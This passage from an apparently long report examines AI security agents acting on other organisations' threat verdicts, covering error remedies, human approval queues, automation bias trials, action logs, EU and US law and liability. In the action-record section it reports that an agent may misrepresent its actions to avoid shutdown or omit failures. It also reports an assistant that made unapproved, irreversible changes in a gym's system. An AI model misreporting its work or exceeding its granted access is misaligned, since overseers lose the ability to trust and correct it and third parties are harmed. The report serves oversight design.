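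A shared block list or detection rule is also data that changes what security software does on many organisations' computers, so the comparison is fair. However, a wrong block is usually easier to undo than a crash, unless it cuts off the identity service or management software that staff may need in order to remove the block.

### Reducing shared errors

The table shows how five remedies might work if all 200 members received an incorrect shared verdict to block their payroll provider. The times and success rates are invented.

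| Remedy | Added delay | Members affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 200 |
| Local veto, using each member's list of essential services | Under a second | Only those that left the provider off the list |
| Staggered execution, in groups of 2, 20 and 178 | 0, 10 or 20 minutes | 2, if somebody notices within ten minutes |
| Independent confirmation from each member's own logs | Seconds to minutes | About 20, if nine checks in ten catch the error |
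| Automatic expiry after an hour | None | 200, for an hour |
| Diverse detectors, with half the members using each of two | None | 100, but twice as often |

A local veto by software takes almost no time or resources, so every member should have one, but it protects only the services that somebody thought to list. A veto by a person covers more but takes minutes, and its default determines what happens when no analyst is available. B's agent could either act on A's verdict after two minutes without an objection, or wait for consent while the intruder keeps the account. The outage also shows that a veto has to cover every kind of instruction that can change a system, including data that looks harmless.

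Staggered execution would probably have helped most in July 2024, because the crashes were immediate and obvious. But it delays the last 178 members by 20 minutes, which is most of the average breakout time. The group can reduce the harm from this delay by letting members that have already seen the attack in their own logs act at once, since they lose most by waiting. The rest can usually wait 20 minutes. Staggering also fails if the error takes longer than ten minutes to show; for example, a wrongly blocked payroll provider might go unnoticed until payday.

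For the clerk's account, confirmation is probably the best of the five. B's agent can search the sign-in log in seconds, and a sign-in from the intruder's address would be strong evidence that A is right. The check has to use evidence that didn't come from A, since a threat feed may only repeat A's report. Confirmation is less suited to early warnings. If A reports a fake page before any of B's employees has visited it, B's logs can't confirm the report, and waiting for a visit would defeat the purpose of the warning. B could block the page without confirmation, after checking its list, but require confirmation before locking an account.

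Automatic expiry limits how long an unnoticed mistake lasts without slowing the response. B's own software should run the timer, because a cancellation from A may never arrive if the block has cut the connection. Expiry can't help when the action has disabled the machine that must reverse it, as happened with the crashed Windows computers. An intruder can wait for a lock to end, so B's agent should look for fresh evidence before the hour is up and renew the lock if it finds any.

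Using diverse detectors doesn't reduce the average number of mistakes. If half the members used one detector and half used another, one or the other would be wrong about once in 16 months instead of once in three years, but each mistake would affect only half the members. Members could instead act only when both detectors agree. If the detectors' errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same day only once in a million days. However, members would miss more attacks, because two detectors that each catch 80% of attacks independently would both catch only 64%. Independence is also hard to ensure, since two vendors' agents may use the same language model or threat feed, and a customer may have no way to find out.

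## Overseeing agents and assigning responsibility

People have to watch the agents and take responsibility for what the agents do, however well a group designs its safeguards. A person can approve an action before it happens, supervise it with the power to stop it, or review it afterwards.

| Form of oversight | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Wiping a device | The intruder keeps working while the request waits |
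| Supervision | Disabling hundreds of accounts, one after another | A single fast action ends before anybody can react |
| Review | Isolating one workstation | The harm has already happened, and somebody has to notice it |

At QNET, Defender finished isolating the computer 26 seconds after deciding to, which would have left a supervisor almost no time to object. But if software disables 20 accounts a minute, a supervisor who reacts within two minutes can stop it after about 40 accounts.

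### 400 approvals a day

Suppose a managed provider has 200 clients, and its agents request two approvals per client each day. If an analyst needs three minutes to check each request, the 400 daily requests take 20 analyst-hours.

One analyst on duty around the clock could just about manage, but would be busy 83% of the time. If requests arrive at random, the average wait before the analyst starts on one is

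0.83 × 3 / (2 × (1 − 0.83)) ≈ 7.5 minutes,

so an answer takes about 10.5 minutes. Real attacks produce requests in bursts, which makes the wait longest when speed matters most.

The analyst could clear the whole queue in just over two hours by spending 20 seconds on each request. Users of other agents have cut review short in similar ways. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

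*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure. Companies that sell agents recognise the problem too. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic told a US government consultation that users start approving prompts without scrutiny once they get used to them. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

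If 40 of the provider's 400 requests met that test, the analyst would spend two hours a day on them, and answers would arrive in just over three minutes on average. An attacker could still flood the analyst by triggering dozens of harmless requests before the one that matters. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates such attacks.

### Whether analysts catch an agent's mistakes

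Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

The best evidence from security work comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which reports a randomised trial of Microsoft's agent. Bono, who works for Microsoft, gave 167 professional analysts 25 reported emails each. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, a control group worked without the agent, and a third group received the emails in the agent's order without knowing the agent had set the order. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added two to each queue, a false "harmless" verdict on a malicious email and a false "malicious" verdict on a harmless one.

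| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Analysts who agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | Analysts who agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

A false "harmless" verdict therefore nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. The control group caught 83% of the same attacks, so the problem seems to be that analysts see the verdict first. Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails the agent labels harmless, because they tend to accept its verdict anyway, and the product already closes such emails. A SOC could instead send analysts a sample of the closed emails with the verdict hidden.

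Bono also writes that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, since the difference between 54% and 48% could be chance. But each analyst saw only one such email, so by a rough calculation the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points. The trial was also far too short to measure fatigue.

Studies in other fields disagree about how strong the bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not, and reports weaker effects when experts did their usual work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), but the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. Bono's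 analysts were also professionals doing familiar work, so expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. Estimating first may have helped the medical experts, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that doing so reduces over-reliance.

### How much safety an approval adds

Suppose 20 of the 400 requested actions are wrong. If analysts accepted false alarms as often as in Bono's trial, they would stop about nine of the 20 and let 11 go ahead. Analysts in the trial also overruled 12% of correct "malicious" verdicts, and at that rate they would block about 46 of the 380 justified actions. These numbers are only illustrative, because classifying an email is a different task from approving an isolation. But they show that human review can introduce more errors than it prevents. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong action does compared with a missed attack.

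*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found a similar acceptance rate outside security. When the software asked people about each action, they approved 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task (40%). In an initial sample of 94 people, rules that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking every time. A SOC's policy should be better than an ordinary user's, but this result is a good reason to test the policy before relying on it.

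The design of the approval screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI's errors less often when correcting them took extra effort. An analyst who can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse will probably approve too many actions. Amazon's agent platform has a mode that lets a person change an action's details before it runs. An analyst could use this to block a server's outside connections instead of isolating the server completely.

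*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agent's output to test whether reviewers are paying attention. If an analyst catches all 30 erroneous requests planted this way, their true miss rate is probably below 10%. The software must prevent planted requests from running. The paper also recommends that reviewers regularly work without AI to keep their skills, and that nobody give an approval they benefit from, which would rule out having a manager whose bonus depends on a short queue approve closures.

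### A usable action record

Review after an action depends on a record that somebody other than the agent can check. Suppose the supplier, B, has hired a managed provider whose agent isolates B's order server after receiving a verdict from SOC A. The provider's record might read:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | A's message; one search of B's sign-in log with no matches; network log unavailable |
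| Model and policy version | The exact model release, its instructions and version 14 of the response policy |
| Confidence | 92 out of 100 from A; 85% of A's past verdicts proved correct |
| Authority relied on | The contract clause on high-confidence threats; no human approval |
| Action | Isolation command at 14:02:10, confirmed by the server's EDR software at 14:02:31 |
| Affected assets | The order server and the website that depends on it |
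| Reversal | The release command, who may give it, and the time of release |

The first field should list searches that failed or found nothing, because an investigator needs to know what the agent did not see. The policy version matters because the provider may have changed the rules since the agent acted.

An agent's own account can't replace this record. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal vulnerabilities it finds. A report can also mislead by leaving something out. For example, a security agent might report that it had contained an intrusion without mentioning that two of ten laptops never received the command. An analyst who read only the report would have no reason to check those two.

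Ordinary software should therefore write the record as it carries out each command. The Directorate recommends that several independent monitoring systems compare agents' reports with system logs, and that a person review any request to delete logs. It also warns that when several agents contribute to one decision, fragmented logs can make it hard to tell which agent caused an error.

That problem is worse when the agents belong to different organisations. A should keep the verdict it sent and the evidence behind it, while the provider should record what it received, how it decided and what it commanded. B needs its own copy of every action on its systems, or it would depend on records held by the company it may want to sue. A shared case number and accurate clocks would let the three match their entries. They could also exchange digital fingerprints of the records each day to reveal later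 alterations. The usual 90 days of storage is too short, because some intrusions go unnoticed for longer.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. People who are aware of automation bias must oversee these systems, and organisations using them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Most security agents probably fall outside this class. One high-risk category covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding.

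The word "solely" could cause arguments. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, excludes a system that monitors an electricity grid's networks for intrusions, alerts staff and works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. It includes a system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operation to support decisions such as shutdowns. An agent that isolates a compromised control computer falls between the two, because its purpose is cybersecurity but a mistake could affect the power supply.

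According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft guidelines also treat a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Adding a human approver doesn't avoid this classification because, as Hogan Lovells explains, oversight doesn't change what the system is for.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The postponed duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for critical infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component, which makes an ordinary security agent somewhat less likely to qualify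 as one.

### Reporting an outage and locking out an employee

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, already applies. Covered organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service, even if no attacker is involved. A defender's own agent could therefore cause a reportable incident by isolating the wrong server.

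Organisations in different countries may have to report to different authorities. The European Commission proposed a single EU entry point, but member states agreed in October 2026 to seek national ones, with more harmonised rules for cross-border incidents (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Talks will begin once the European Parliament settles its own position.

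When an agent locks out an employee, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) explains that these decisions are lawful only in listed cases, such as contractual necessity or explicit consent. Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so consent is a weak basis for locking them out.

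A half-hour lock that a telephone call can end is probably not significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, but one that costs somebody a week's pay may well be. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and was not persuaded that the human involvement was more than symbolic. Later that year, in the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the reasoning in these cases, an employer may still be subject to Article 22 if its analyst approves every lock in five seconds, and a verdict from another organisation might itself count as the decision.

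The Commission wanted to loosen this rule, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise among member states dropped the change to Article 22. For now, an employer should give locked-out staff a telephone number that works without their account, answered by someone with the authority to restore the account.

### Acting in another organisation's systems

In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user by making unapproved changes in the gym's system. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user had the right to authorise a booking, but not changes to the gym's records.

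The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and makes no exception for defenders. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 would have created a limited exception, but neither became law. The 2015 information-sharing law allows a company to operate defensive measures on another organisation's systems, but only with written consent. It protects companies from liability for monitoring and sharing information, but not for operating defensive measures.

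If A's agent locked an account at B without an agreement, A could therefore face criminal and civil claims even if the account was compromised. It is much less clear whether an approval from B's agent would count as written consent, so the two organisations would do better to sign an agreement in advance that names the permitted actions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who may access certain information doesn't break the Act merely by using it for an improper purpose. A mistaken action within agreed access is therefore more likely to lead to a contract dispute than a prosecution.

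### A dispute over B's server

In the example record, A's verdict was wrong. The provider's agent isolated the order server at 14:02, and B's customers could no longer place orders. A noticed its mistake at 14:20 but had no way to send a correction that the provider's agent would act on. B's staff restored the server at 17:02, after a three-hour outage and $300,000 in losses.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
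|---|---|---|
| A | The verdict, its stated confidence and any correction | Checked the evidence, or telephoned the provider at 14:20 |
| Provider | The decision to trust A, and the isolation | Called B when its own search found nothing |
| B | The provider's authority, the list of essential servers and its backup arrangements | Required approval for the order server |

The contract between B and the provider gives the provider permission to isolate servers, so isolating them probably wasn't unlawful access. If the contract caps damages at a year's fees of $120,000, B would normally have to bear at least $180,000 of the loss even if the provider was at fault. B generally can't avoid its contractual obligations to its customers by blaming the provider. It may also have to report the outage under NIS2.

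Contractual caps on liability don't always hold. After the July 2024 outage, Delta sued CrowdStrike over losses that it put at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited its liability to a few million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and of computer trespass, the latter because Delta said it had never authorised the update that caused the outage. The ruling didn't decide either claim, but a provider whose agent exceeds its agreed authority can't be sure that its cap will apply.

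A claim against A would be harder. A and B have no contract, and without one, courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. In the US, the sharing law might protect A for sending the warning, though courts would have to decide whether the law covers an agent's mistaken verdict. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but compensate only individuals, so B couldn't use them to recover its lost sales.

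Nobody has settled how carefully a provider must check an outside agent's verdict. The provider could say that A's confidence of 92 met the contract's "high-confidence" test. B could reply that only 85% of A's past verdicts had proved correct and that the provider's own search found no support. A contract that defined "high-confidence" by past precision would remove this argument. The parties could also disagree about the period after 14:20, when A knew the verdict was wrong and the provider did not.

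### Four proposals for joint oversight

Limits agreed in advance would have helped most in this case. The parties could have ruled that one outside verdict is never enough to isolate a listed server, while still letting the provider block that server's connections to unfamiliar addresses. Such limits require few resources and take effect before the harm occurs, but somebody has to keep the list of servers up to date.

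A common stop procedure would let any member suspend automatic actions based on a doubtful verdict and restore whatever those actions had cut off. If A had been able to use it at 14:20, the outage would have lasted about 18 minutes and cost about $30,000. The procedure needs strong identity checks, since an intruder could use it to stop everyone's defences at once. It should stop only actions that depend on the disputed verdict and leave each member's own detection running. Members would have to rehearse it, including at weekends.

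After an incident, a shared review can help protect other organisations from a similar one. The Cyber Solidarity Act lets ENISA review major incidents, but an outage at one supplier is unlikely to qualify. The US Cyber Safety Review Board did similar work until the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A smaller group of organisations would have to run its own reviews, and participants may say little if lawyers can use their words in court. The group could agree to share full records of the agents' actions but keep its discussions confidential as far as the law allows.

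An outside auditor could check whether members follow the limits, test the stop procedure and plant errors for reviewers to find. If the auditor had the kind of access OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face intrusion, it might also discover that several members rely on the same threat feed. No member could see this from its own records. But an audit covers only the versions the auditor tested. A small group should probably start with the limits and the stop procedure, then pay for an audit before letting agents act on one another's verdicts without approval.
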